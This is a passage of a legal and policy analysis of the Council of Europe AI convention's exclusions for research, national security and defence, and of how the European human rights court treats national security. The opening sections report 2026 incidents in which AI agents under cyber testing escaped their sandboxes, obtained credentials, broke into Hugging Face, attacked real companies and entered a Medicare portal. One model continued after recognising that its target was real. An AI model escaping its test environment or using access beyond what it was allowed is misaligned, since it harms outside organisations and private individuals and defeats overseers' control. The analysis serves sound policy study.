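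Whether the convention covers an unreleased model may also depend on how the developer's staff use it. Using it to design the next model is plainly research and development, but using it to screen job applicants is not. The convention's text is unclear on this point, which matters for catastrophic risk because a model could escape human control inside its developer before any customer has used it.

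**Test agents escaped and hacked outside systems** several times in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July test of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. The test machines were not supposed to have open internet access, but AI agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. They obtained credentials and some private data. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first statement that the agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services.

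Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of a total of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

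In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

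None of these incidents came under the convention, which is not in force and has not been ratified by the United States. If it had applied, the exception for testing would probably have brought most of them under the convention. Stolen credentials and company databases can expose private information, and the exception requires only the potential to interfere with rights, not proof that anyone was harmed.

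A developer could argue that it had planned a sealed test, and that the words "undertaken in such a way" refer to the plan. This defence would be weak for Anthropic's tests, because the internet connection was open from the start, even if the company believed otherwise. It would be stronger for the first escape at OpenAI, where the agents exploited an unknown flaw. But OpenAI reports that one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Another escape was therefore foreseeable by July, even though the staff who handled a related security incident that month did not recognise the significance of the earlier one.

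The May escape also took place during training, which the Explanatory Report lists separately from testing. The words "similar activities" should cover this kind of training, because agents in it attempt tasks on real computers much as they do in a test. If a model has already been released when its developer tests it, the research exclusion does not apply.

A less harmful case shows how far the exception might extend. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The model could still have interfered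 with patients' rights, because an agent able to enter a restricted health portal might have found their records there. This is a stronger argument than a developer's possible reply that reading unpublished statistics interferes with nobody's rights.

Another practical weakness of the exception is that it depends on someone noticing the escape. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only about a week after it happened. Anthropic found its incidents in July, although the earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not detected them. The Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal heard from OpenAI on 10 September, almost three months after the event. During such delays, a developer may sincerely believe that its research is outside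 the treaty.

**Police use.** The convention applies in full when a police force uses a frontier model to search a suspected fraudster's emails, because the force is a public authority and the model is in use. Its application to terrorism is less certain, since a party may exclude police work where national security is at stake. A plot to release a virus in an airport is a crime, a threat to public security and very likely a threat to national security. The government could therefore exclude police work against such a plot, which is among the catastrophic risks that matter most here, although the force would still have to respect human rights law.

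The table gives the result for each case.

| Case | Clause that matters most | Does the convention apply? | Is the text clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial training run | Research exclusion | Not until release | Mostly; unclear for updates to released models |
| Same model at an intelligence agency | Security exclusion | To the agency's use, only if the party chooses; to the public version, yes | Unclear for work that serves both |
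| Model ordered by a defence ministry | Defence exclusion | No | Yes, unless a civilian version follows |
| Unreleased model used by its developer | Research exclusion | Depends on the meaning of "made available for use" | No |
| Test agent that hacks an outside system | Exception for testing | Probably | Unclear if the developer could not have foreseen the escape |
| Police use | Duty on public authorities | Yes | Unclear where national security is also at stake |

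### Which clause removes the most?

If only the security exclusion were deleted, the convention would cover intelligence agencies' use of frontier models and much of the work of adapting models for those agencies. It would still not cover military models. It also would not cover a model that an agency was building for itself, at least until the agency began to use it, because the research exclusion applies to governments as well as companies.

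The research exclusion removes from the convention the training of all commercial frontier models, contained tests of their dangerous abilities, and unreleased models in company laboratories. It excludes much more frontier activity than the national security exclusion does, since all models go through development but only some go to security agencies. It also covers the period when a developer first finds out what a new model can do.

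The exclusions also differ in the obligations they remove. An intelligence agency is a public authority, so deleting the security exclusion would subject it to the whole convention. For independent companies, deleting the research exclusion would add only the duty in Article 3(1)(b). That would be a substantial change in a country that had made Norway's choice, but a government that had made Ukraine's might be able to satisfy the treaty with voluntary commitments its companies had already made.

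For commercial models, the research exclusion postpones most duties until release, and the latitude the convention gives governments over companies can make those duties light. Together, the two clauses remove or weaken the convention's control over more frontier models, and more of the work on them, than the security exclusion does. The security exclusion frees a smaller group of users from stronger duties, for as long as the government wishes.

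Which of these matters more depends on the danger. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the research exclusion and the rules for companies probably determine whether the convention could have helped beforehand. If an intelligence agency uses a released model to attack another country's power grid, neither the research exclusion nor states' latitude over independent companies matters.

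## What would the convention require about catastrophic risk if nothing were excluded?

Without Articles 3(2) to 3(4), the AI convention would cover intelligence agencies, armed forces and models still in training. A government that ratified it would have to look for, reduce and document the risks of AI systems, and have an independent body check that it had done so. But the government would decide for itself how much testing was enough and whether any use was too dangerous to allow. The convention has no rule against releasing a model with a particular dangerous ability, and no institution that could order a government to block a release.

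Article 3(1) would stay in place, so the duties of independent companies would still depend on their government's choice about the private sector. We assume here that the government, like Norway, has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to companies too, because that gives the convention its greatest reach.

### Managing the risks

Article 16 of the AI convention is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must reflect the severity and probability of potential impacts, apply throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also require testing before a system is first made available and again after significant changes.

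Under the convention, a developer might have to test a frontier model before release to find out whether it can help someone make a nerve agent, and repeat the test after each major update. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says that testing may include giving independent auditors access to the system. But it also lets a party require developers to assess only certain categories of AI. A government that left frontier models out of those categories would have to argue that this was proportionate to their risks, but nobody could overrule its decision.

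Article 16(4) requires a party to assess whether a moratorium, ban or other measure is needed only where the party itself objects to a use of AI, and it does not require the party to adopt any measure. The word "uses" also fits some of the worst dangers poorly. Training a model is not clearly a use of it, and nobody is using an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

### Oversight, reliability and warnings

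Article 8 calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements". The Explanatory Report lists many possible tools, including "continuous monitoring of current developing capabilities", which resembles the tests for dangerous abilities that frontier developers already run. Article 9 requires accountability for harm, which a party could provide through civil or criminal liability. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

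Article 12 is looser. Parties must take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability, and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. Stoyanova points out that a party must promote reliability, not ensure it. Under this article, a government could require developers to protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. It could also leave that protection up to the developers.

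Under Article 25(2), parties must exchange "relevant and useful" information about AI with significant effects on human rights, again "as appropriate". Without the security exclusion, this duty would cover what intelligence agencies learned, such as a way to get a public model to explain nerve agents. The article sets no deadline for warnings, even urgent ones.

Article 26, on independent oversight, would probably change secret programmes more than any other article, because a defence ministry training its own model would have to answer to an overseer. The overseer could sit inside a government body if it were independent enough of the officials it was checking. Stoyanova notes that the commentary does not mention independence from companies. This is a weakness for frontier AI, because much of the expertise an overseer needs is in the companies it would be checking.

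### Does a catastrophe count as harm to human rights?

An engineered pandemic would kill people, and the main human rights treaties protect the right to life. A long power cut could close courts and stop an election. The convention covers activities with the "potential to interfere" with rights, so its duties can apply before anyone is harmed. Its preamble also encourages parties to consider wider risks to human health. A government could not reasonably dismiss these dangers as outside the convention's subject.

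The convention's human rights framing still fits some catastrophic risks badly. Stoyanova observes that human rights law concentrates on specific harms to identifiable people. If an AI system wrongly assesses an asylum seeker, that person can use the remedies in Article 14, which provides for information about the system and a way to complain. People who might die in an attack next year do not know that they will be among the victims, and they have no decision to contest.

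Governments could take account of both severity and probability, as Article 16 requires, and still respond very differently to an unlikely catastrophe, because the article does not specify how to combine the two. Suppose an assessment finds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will enable an attack that kills a million people. One government could ban the model because the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which is enough to get most products banned. Another could conclude that the attack will almost certainly not happen and only issue some guidance.

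Loss of control fits the convention worst. The Explanatory Report says human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This seems to address loss of control, but the passage explains Article 15, which concerns AI that makes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights. A model that writes software for its developer makes no such decision before it escapes. Article 5 is about preventing people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, so it fits a general who plans a coup with AI better than an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes. That leaves Article 16, which covers risks "posed by artificial intelligence systems" whether or not anyone intended them.

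### What the convention lacks

Several rules that people often propose for frontier models are missing from the AI convention, and deleting the exclusions would not add them.

- No level of dangerous capability, or of computing power used in training, triggers stricter duties.
- A developer does not need a licence to train or release a model.
- Nobody outside the developer has to evaluate the model.
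- There is no security standard for model weights.
- No court can decide whether a party has broken the convention.

A party could introduce any of the first four under its own law, but it could also introduce none of them.

The first draft was stricter. According to Stoyanova, it distinguished levels of risk, provided for outright bans on some systems, and required national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban. The second draft, in January 2023, dropped the risk levels and the authorities' banning procedure. The reasons are unknown because the negotiating records are confidential.

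According to Hoxtell, the European Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about attracting many countries than about an ambitious text. They could accept a less ambitious text because the AI Act would bind EU members anyway. This preference was largely separate from the argument over national security, and it would have left the duties general even if the treaty had covered the security services.

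### How a government could comply

Most of the duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The word "maintain" allows a government to rely on laws and institutions it already has. It must first assess the risks, but it need not change its existing rules if it concludes that they are good enough.

New measures do not have to be laws either. Under the Explanatory Report, governments can rely on guidance and other non-binding measures for the whole convention, including the chapters that Norway has promised to apply to companies. This narrows the difference between Norway's choice and Ukraine's. A government with no measures against a serious risk would still be in breach, but one with weak measures could argue that they suited its circumstances.

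### Reports and meetings

If nothing were excluded, each party's reports would have to cover AI in its armed forces and intelligence agencies. But a country's first report may come as late as two years after it joins, and by then the frontier models in use when it joined would probably be obsolete.

The Conference of the Parties decides what the reports must contain, under rules of procedure that it adopts by consensus. One persistent government could therefore block rules that demanded much detail. Hoxtell expects the states that ratify first to set the pattern. In Hoxtell's view they face a dilemma, because extensive disclosure could be among the treaty's most useful contributions but could also deter other countries from joining.

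The AI convention sets no timetable for the Conference's meetings. The Secretary General calls one when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for it. A single government that learned of a dangerous model could not insist on a meeting. The Conference could discuss the danger and make recommendations, but it could not inspect a laboratory, fine a party or order a model withdrawn. It can help settle a dispute under Article 29 only if the governments involved agree.

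### The safety language that did not survive

The draft that the Council of Europe published in December 2023 contained several provisions better suited to catastrophic risks than those in the final convention. Some of these ideas remain in the Explanatory Report, which is not binding.

| Subject | December 2023 draft | Final convention | Explanatory Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing risks | "Severity, duration and reversibility" | "Severity and probability" | Duration and reversibility are also "very important" |
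| Safety | Requirements for "adequate safety", among other qualities | Requirements "could" cover "quality and security" | AI should be "secure and safe by design" |
| Whistleblowers | Parties must protect them | No provision | Protection is "one option, in some cases" |
| Health | Measures to "preserve health" | Preamble encourages parties to consider health | No similar duty |
| Bans | Parties must "put in place mechanisms" for them | Parties must "assess the need" for them | Each party decides |

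Governments had not agreed to most of this language. All the draft wording on whistleblowers, safety and bans was in square brackets, which marked text still under negotiation, and one variant of the safety article was already weaker than the version in the table. The final text is stronger than the draft in one respect. The draft mentioned testing only before first use, and the convention adds testing after significant modifications, which is valuable for frontier models because companies keep updating them.

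Dropping "reversibility" from the draft probably weakened the convention only slightly. The term would have made governments consider explicitly whether a harm can be undone. An official can correct a wrongly refused benefit, but nobody can recall a virus or stolen model weights. Still, most people would regard an irreversible disaster as more severe than a temporary one, so a careful government would reach the same result under the final wording.

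The whistleblower provision is a bigger loss. Often only a few employees know early on that a model has a dangerous ability, and a government cannot manage a risk it has not heard about. The draft would have required every party to protect people who reported such risks. Under the final text, an engineer who tells a regulator that her employer has hidden a test result has only whatever protection national law gives her.

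### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has also produced a method for assessing the risks of AI systems, called HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment). It developed the method with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, and the committee that drafted the convention published it in November 2024. Users work out how an AI system could affect people's rights and democratic institutions, then document the risks and plan how to reduce them.

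HUDERIA is not legally binding, so it could not compel a frontier developer to test for anything. A party may use another method to meet Article 16, and a country that has not signed the convention may use HUDERIA. Hoxtell reports that the Council has tested it with member and observer states, and that a training course in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries. HUDERIA could help a ministry that had never assessed an AI system. A common method could also make national assessments more alike, although HUDERIA is flexible enough that countries may apply it inconsistently.

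### Can abstract duties be strong ones?

Stoyanova argues that the convention's lack of detail does not necessarily make its duties weak. She compares it with the EU's AI Act, which sorts many systems by level of risk. Under the Act, a system that helps officials examine asylum claims is high-risk by default, but it can lose that label if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Developers can argue that their systems fall outside such detailed categories. The convention has no such categories, so its general duties apply to every system within its scope. She also expects its principles to help courts work out what human rights law requires of governments that use or regulate AI.

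This argument is good for asylum systems but less convincing for frontier models, because her comparison concerns the Act's high-risk list and not its separate rules for general-purpose models. It also depends on suitable cases reaching the courts, and when she wrote in 2025, the Strasbourg court had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system.

Suppose a company is about to release a model. Its tests show that the model can help someone with a biology degree fix failed experiments with a contagious virus. The company has added filters that block most requests for this kind of help.

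One government interprets Article 16 strictly. Its regulator delays the release until an outside laboratory has tried to get past the filters, and warns the other parties about what the laboratory finds. The convention and its commentary would support every step.

A second government has published guidance advising developers to test for biological misuse and recommending HUDERIA. The company follows the guidance, decides its filters are good enough and releases the model. Eight months later a man gets past the filters and starts an outbreak that kills 40,000 people.

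It is hard to say whether the second government has broken the convention. In Stoyanova's account of human rights law, a state's responsibility for failing to prevent harm depends on what it knew or should have known, whether it could have prevented or reduced the harm, and whether it could reasonably have been expected to act. The government could reply that it never saw the test results, that the man also used textbooks and a foreign model, and that delaying releases would have damaged its industry. Critics could answer that it should have asked for the results, since Article 26 requires an overseer with real powers. They would have a good case, but they could not bring it before any court.

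The government would be in a worse position if its own defence ministry had built the model, because it could hardly claim not to know about the ministry's tests. Without the exclusions, the convention would therefore demand more of state programmes than of private ones.

The duty does require something, since a government that read the alarming results and did nothing would clearly breach it. But a rule against releasing such a model before an outside laboratory had tested its filters would have exposed the failure on the day of release, eight months before the outbreak.

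## How does the European Convention on Human Rights treat national security?

The ECHR has no exclusion for national security or defence. The treaty still applies when an intelligence service reads someone's messages or an army locks up one of its own soldiers, and the government has to justify itself if the person complains to the Strasbourg court. National security is an accepted reason for restricting some rights, such as privacy and free expression, but never for torture.

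CINGO and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly wanted the AI convention to treat national security in roughly this way. The Strasbourg court has been ruling on secret surveillance since 1978, so there is a long record for judging the approach. Governments have lost many of these cases, usually because their laws lacked safeguards and rarely because the court doubted the threat.

### The limitation clauses

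Article 8 of the ECHR protects private life, the home and correspondence, Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and Article 11 protects freedom of assembly and association. The second paragraph of each article lets a government restrict the right for listed reasons, including national security. The European Court of Human Rights set out how such restrictions apply to secret surveillance in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a ruling on the mass interception of messages.

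If a security service used an AI model to search the phone records of everyone at a protest for people who might turn violent, the government would have to point to a law that allowed the search. A secret instruction from a minister would not be enough, because the public must be able to read the law and understand when the service may use such a power. But nobody is entitled to know when the service will use it on them.

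The search must also serve one of the aims listed in Article 8. Governments rarely fail this part of the test, because the court usually accepts within a few sentences that a surveillance law is meant to protect national security.

Finally, the search must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means it has to meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to it. The court gives governments some latitude in judging this, called the margin of appreciation, and does not ask whether it would have made the same choice. The margin is wide when a government decides how to protect national security. But a government could use secret powers to destroy democracy while claiming to defend it, so the court insists on "adequate and effective guarantees against abuse".

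Most surveillance cases depend on those guarantees. Judges in Strasbourg cannot easily tell whether a suspect was dangerous, but they can check whether a statute requires someone outside the agency to approve a warrant. They also look at how long the surveillance may last, what happens to the data and who checks the agency's work. Babická and Giacomin point out that the court has been inconsistent about how much latitude it gives governments in security cases, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

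### Derogation and the rights that never yield

Article 15 lets governments derogate from the Convention only in "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". A government's measures must be strictly necessary and consistent with its other obligations under international law, and the government must explain them to the Council of Europe's Secretary General. The British legal scholars Fenwick and Fenwick write in *The role of derogations from the ECHR* that derogations are meant to let states respond to an emergency while remaining within the treaty.

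Even in an emergency, a government may not torture or enslave people, or punish them for acts that were not crimes at the time. It also may not derogate from the right to life, except for deaths that result from lawful acts of war. The right to life has some exceptions that apply even without a derogation. For example, police may kill someone if this is absolutely necessary to save another person from unlawful violence.

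The court usually accepts a government's judgment that an emergency exists. According to its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), it did so for terrorism in Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey, for the threat to Britain after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and for the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016. A government can derogate from the convention before a disaster happens, so good intelligence that a group was about to release an engineered virus would probably be enough.

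This deference has exceptions. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, rejected the claim of Greece's military rulers that their country faced an emergency. In 2021 the court found that Armenia had not shown that demonstrations after an election threatened the life of the nation. Even a valid derogation does not excuse everything a government does while the derogation is in force. Turkey relied on its emergency in the case of a man convicted of insulting the president, but the court found no connection between the emergency and the conviction.

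The court has been less strict about how long an emergency can last. Its factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogations as temporary, but the guide says the court has never explicitly required the emergency itself to be temporary. The emergency in Northern Ireland lasted for decades. Critics see this as the weakest part of the system, because measures meant for a crisis can become ordinary law.

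### Why the armed forces are not exempt

The Strasbourg court rules on military matters because it applies the ECHR, not the Council of Europe's Statute, which is the source of the AI convention's defence exclusion. States that ratify the ECHR promise to secure its rights to everyone within their jurisdiction, including soldiers.

The court confirmed in *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976) that the ECHR covers soldiers. Five Dutch conscripts had complained about punishments for disciplinary offences such as absence without leave and reckless driving. The court noted that the ECHR exempts military service from its ban on forced labour and allows extra restrictions on soldiers' freedom of association. Neither provision would make sense if the treaty did not cover soldiers.

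The Netherlands lost on two points, because it had detained one of the men for longer than its own law allowed and a military court had heard three of the cases in private. But it won on free expression. Two of the conscripts had helped to publish a magazine that the army thought would undermine discipline, and the European Court accepted that an army may need to punish this.

Article 15 also suggests that the ECHR covers defence, since it provides for war. How far the ECHR applies to troops abroad is disputed, but where it applies, the court adapts it to military conditions. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), about a man whom British forces had captured in Iraq, the court read the right to liberty together with the Geneva Conventions. It accepted that an army may intern prisoners of war and dangerous civilians, even though the ECHR does not mention internment and Britain had not derogated.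 The court therefore did not have to judge wartime detention by peacetime standards, even though the ECHR covers defence.

### Two early victories for governments

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open letters and tap telephones. They accepted that the state needed such powers, but objected that it did not have to tell people afterwards that they had been monitored, and that those people could not go to the ordinary courts.

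The German government replied that none of the five had ever been under surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights let the case proceed anyway, because otherwise a government could defeat the right to privacy by keeping its violations secret. It added that powers of secret surveillance, "characterising as they do the police state", were tolerable only where strictly necessary to protect democratic institutions.

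The court still ruled for Germany. German law allowed surveillance only when there were factual grounds for suspecting someone of certain serious crimes and other methods would fail or be much harder. It covered only suspects and their presumed contacts, and prohibited general or exploratory surveillance. A minister ordered each measure, and a parliamentary board and an independent commission supervised the system. The court would have preferred supervision by a judge, but it considered these checks sufficient.

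*Leander v. Sweden* (1987) was harder for the applicant because he did not know what he was accused of. Torsten Leander, a carpenter, lost a temporary job at a naval museum after a security check, and the police would not show him his file.

The court agreed that keeping and releasing the file interfered with his private life, but it gave Sweden wide discretion and unanimously found no breach of Article 8. Of the twelve safeguards the government had listed, the court gave particular weight to the presence of members of parliament on the national police board, each of whom could block the release of a file to an employer. The court also held, by four votes to three, that Leander had an effective way to complain within Sweden, because the majority thought that several limited remedies were adequate when taken together. The court's president, Rolv Ryssdal, dissented because nobody fully independent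 of the government had the power both to investigate the file and to correct a mistake.

Later evidence supported the dissenters, because it showed that the safeguards the court had found adequate on paper had failed in Leander's own case. Leander's lawyer saw the whole file in October 1997. According to Statewatch's *Sweden*, it showed that the police had listed Leander only because of his political opinions, and that the government had misled the court. Swedish law prohibited such entries, and the court had counted that prohibition among the limits on police discretion. A month later the government admitted that Leander had never been a security risk and paid him 400,000 kronor.

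### Deportation, torture and detention without trial

In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the government wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, to India because it considered him a threat to national security. He denied that he was a threat and said that the Indian police would torture him. Article 3's ban on torture also forbids a government from sending someone to a country where they face a real risk of torture.

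The European Court of Human Rights considered only what would happen to Chahal in India, and did not weigh this risk against the danger he might pose in Britain. Reports from Amnesty International, India's own human rights commission and the US State Department described serious abuses by the police in Punjab, who had also pursued Sikh militants far outside their own state. The court did not question the Indian government's good faith in promising that Chahal would be safe, but it doubted that the government could control its police.

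*Sikh's expulsion would breach human rights* (1996), a law report in The Independent, records that Chahal won this part of the case by 12 votes to 7. The dissenters accepted that Britain could not torture anyone itself, but thought a state deciding whether to deport someone should be able to weigh the threat to its security against the risk to him. A government that believes a man is planning mass murder may find the majority's rule very hard to accept. But if a large enough threat could justify torture, every government that wanted to use it would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

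Chahal had also spent more than six years in detention. British courts could not properly review his detention because the government would not show them the evidence. An advisory panel that included experienced judges had seen it, and the European Court thought this was enough to show that the detention was not arbitrary. But the panel did not count as a court, because its advice was not binding and Chahal was not allowed a lawyer before it. Britain responded in 1997 by creating a special tribunal that can examine secret evidence, with security-cleared lawyers to represent the interests of people who are not allowed to see it.

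After 11 September 2001, Britain suspected some foreigners of terrorism but, because of the ruling, could not deport them to countries where they might be tortured. It also did not want to put them on trial, so Parliament allowed the government to detain them indefinitely without charge, and Britain derogated from the right to liberty.

*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned eleven of these detainees. The court accepted that Britain faced an emergency, although no other European state had derogated in response to the same threat. It rejected the detentions because the law applied only to foreigners. British citizens were also suspected of links to al-Qaeda, and the government had dealt with them without detaining them indefinitely. The government could not explain why it needed harsher treatment for suspects who differed only in nationality.

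Britain's highest court had reached the same conclusion in December 2004, and Parliament replaced the detentions with other restrictions a few months later. The Strasbourg judgment confirmed a change that national judges had already forced. The system is meant to work this way, with national judges applying the ECHR themselves, but it depends on their willingness to rule against their government on security.

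### From targeted surveillance to bulk interception

Roman Zakharov, a publisher in St Petersburg, complained that Russian mobile networks had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to everyone's calls. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court allowed people to challenge a surveillance law without such proof if the law could apply to them and their country offered no effective remedy.

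Russian law required a judge's permission for interception. But the security service did not have to show that permission to the phone company, so it could intercept communications without asking a judge. Judges who received requests often did not check for reasonable suspicion. The court unanimously found that Russia had violated Article 8. Its review was more demanding than in Leander because it looked at how the safeguards worked in practice.

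In *Big Brother Watch*, journalists and campaign groups challenged a British system that collected large amounts of international internet traffic and then searched it. They brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of British and American surveillance in 2013. Germany had won in 1978 partly because its law prohibited general surveillance, but in 2021 the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, which it considered vital for finding unknown threats.

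The court gave governments a wide margin of appreciation in deciding whether to intercept communications in bulk, but a narrower one in how they run the system. They need "end-to-end safeguards": a body independent of the executive must approve the operation at the start, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and there must be independent supervision and review afterwards. The approving body does not have to be a court.

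The British system had three defects.

- A government minister approved the warrants, and no independent body did.
- Applications for warrants did not specify the categories of search terms that analysts would use.
- Analysts could search for an identifiable person, for example by email address, without prior approval inside the agency.

The court praised Britain's surveillance commissioner and its complaints tribunal but held that they could not make up for these gaps. All 17 judges found that the system violated the right to privacy and gave too little protection to journalists' confidential material.

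Britain won the part of the case about obtaining intelligence from foreign agencies. Twelve of the 17 judges considered the rules for requesting such material adequate, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). Four of the other five dissented only on this point, in the *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* of Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021). Their disagreement matters because an agency that faces strict rules at home may be tempted to ask an ally for the same information.

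### What if the government will not show its documents?

The Strasbourg court cannot search a ministry or seize a file, but Article 38 of the ECHR requires governments to give it the help it needs. The court can rule that a government has broken this duty.

It did so in *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013). The applicants were relatives of Polish prisoners whom the Soviet secret police murdered in the 1940 Katyn massacre. Russia had closed its investigation in 2004 and classified the decision that explained why. When the court asked for a copy, Russia refused on grounds of national security.

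The court acknowledged that it was poorly placed to challenge a government's judgement about what endangers national security. But it expected an independent Russian body to have examined the government's claim properly, and the Russian courts had not done so. It was hard to see how a decision about a massacre more than sixty years earlier could threaten the country. Russia could also have offered an edited copy of the decision or asked for restrictions on who could read it. The court unanimously found a breach of Article 38.

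The relatives gained little else. The document stayed secret, and most of the judges held that the court had no power to rule on the investigation because the killings took place too long before Russia joined the ECHR.

The court can do more when it is able to establish the facts without the state's cooperation. In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), Poland would not hand over documents about a secret CIA prison on its territory. The court established what had happened from flight records, expert testimony and declassified American documents, and ruled against Poland. It could do this because years of investigations had already made much of the evidence public. It would be far more difficult to do the same for an AI programme that nobody outside the responsible agency had heard of.

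### Judgments since 2024

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court considered an order requiring the messaging service Telegram to help the security service decrypt messages. EU Reporter's *European Court of Human Rights bans weakening of secure end-to-endencryption* describes the ruling as a ban on generally weakening secure encryption. The court reasoned that a backdoor meant for a few suspects would endanger everyone's messages, since criminals could exploit it too. Russia had left the ECHR in September 2022, but the court can still rule on what Russia did before then.

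In May 2024, Poland lost a broader case over its surveillance laws, including one on terrorism (*Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) has summarised a case against Ukraine in which the authorities had tapped the phones of officials accused of corruption, and their lawyer's phone, but could not produce documents showing that anyone had legally authorised it.

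*Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), decided on 3 February, concerned secret "integrity tests" of state employees. The court objected that Hungary could order the tests indiscriminately and without adequate safeguards. The employees kept their right to privacy while working for the state.

In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), decided two weeks later, an environmental association challenged rules that let Bulgaria's security agency place its officers in private organisations under "cover". The officers conceal only their employer and may not use surveillance equipment. The rules originally required the organisation's consent, but the government removed that requirement in 2018 after the agency complained that some organisations would not cooperate. Lawyers in private practice are exempt because the bar objected. Green Alliance did not claim that anyone had infiltrated it.

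The court applied its surveillance principles by analogy and found a violation. *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, a law blog analysis by Vassileva (2026), describes the gaps: the head of the agency could approve a deployment without consulting anyone outside it, deployments had no time limit, and there were no rules for storing what the agents learned. The government suggested that people could sue the agents, but the court saw a "level of unreality" in this because the targets had no lawful way of finding out about the agents.

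*Green Alliance* is relevant to AI because the agents used no surveillance technology. The court looked at how much the agents could learn about people and who controlled the agents. It could apply the same principles to an AI agent that read an organisation's emails, even without a treaty that mentions AI.

The court ruled on the CIA prisons again on 7 July 2026. Strasbourg Observers reports that the court found several violations in *Al Nashiri v. Lithuania* because the CIA had held the same man in Lithuania for more than five months. The prison had closed in 2006.

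### How well has the system worked?

The table shows when the applicants filed their cases and when the court decided them. It includes another Bulgarian case, *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria*, in which the court condemned the country's rules on secret surveillance and access to communications data (Euronews, 2022).

| Case | Filed | Decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klass | 1971 | 1978 | Germany won |
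| Leander | 1980 | 1987 | Sweden won |
| Chahal | 1993 | 1996 | Deportation blocked |
| A. and Others | 2005 | 2009 | Derogation failed |
| Roman Zakharov | 2006 | 2015 | Interception law condemned |
| Ekimdzhiev | 2012 | 2022 | Surveillance law condemned |
| Big Brother Watch | 2013 | 2021 | Bulk system condemned, bulk interception allowed |
| Green Alliance | 2022 | 2026 | Infiltration rules condemned |

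Defenders of the system can point out that it has changed how states behave. Britain set up a new tribunal after *Chahal*. After the first *Big Brother Watch* ruling in 2018, it tightened its rules on journalists' material before the final judgment. In *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe’s highest human rights court* (2021), the campaign group behind that case expected every European bulk surveillance system to need prior independent authorisation. The agencies have kept their powers. The court has accepted secret files, secret evidence and bulk interception, so its record does not support the fear that judicial review would make intelligence work impossible.

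Privacy campaigners see the same concessions as a defeat. In a separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch*, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque warned that the majority had opened the way to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the majority for no longer treating access to intercepted data as a separate interference with privacy. A government can meet a list of procedural requirements and still watch as many people as before. Leander's case shows that good procedures give little protection if officials lie about what is in the file.

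The criticism about procedure seems right but incomplete. An outsider who must approve each operation can refuse, and an agency that must record its reasons leaves evidence for a later investigation. A treaty that excluded the agency would provide neither safeguard. But these safeguards work only where the state cooperates. Vassileva doubts that *Green Alliance* will change much in Bulgaria, since the Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, still had concerns about the *Ekimdzhiev* reforms in March 2026. Russia ignored many judgments for years before it left.

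The delays are a more serious weakness for AI, because a late ruling can improve the next surveillance law but cannot undo a catastrophe. Several of these cases took seven years or more, and Britain had already replaced the law at issue in *Big Brother Watch* before the final judgment.

The limitation clauses also apply only once a state has interfered with someone's rights. An agency that uses a model to search private messages has clearly done so. A defence ministry that trains a model able to design biological weapons may not have interfered with anyone's rights yet, unless it used their personal data. To challenge the ministry before a disaster, an applicant would have to rely on the state's separate duty to protect life.

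## What do the security clauses of other human-rights treaties do?

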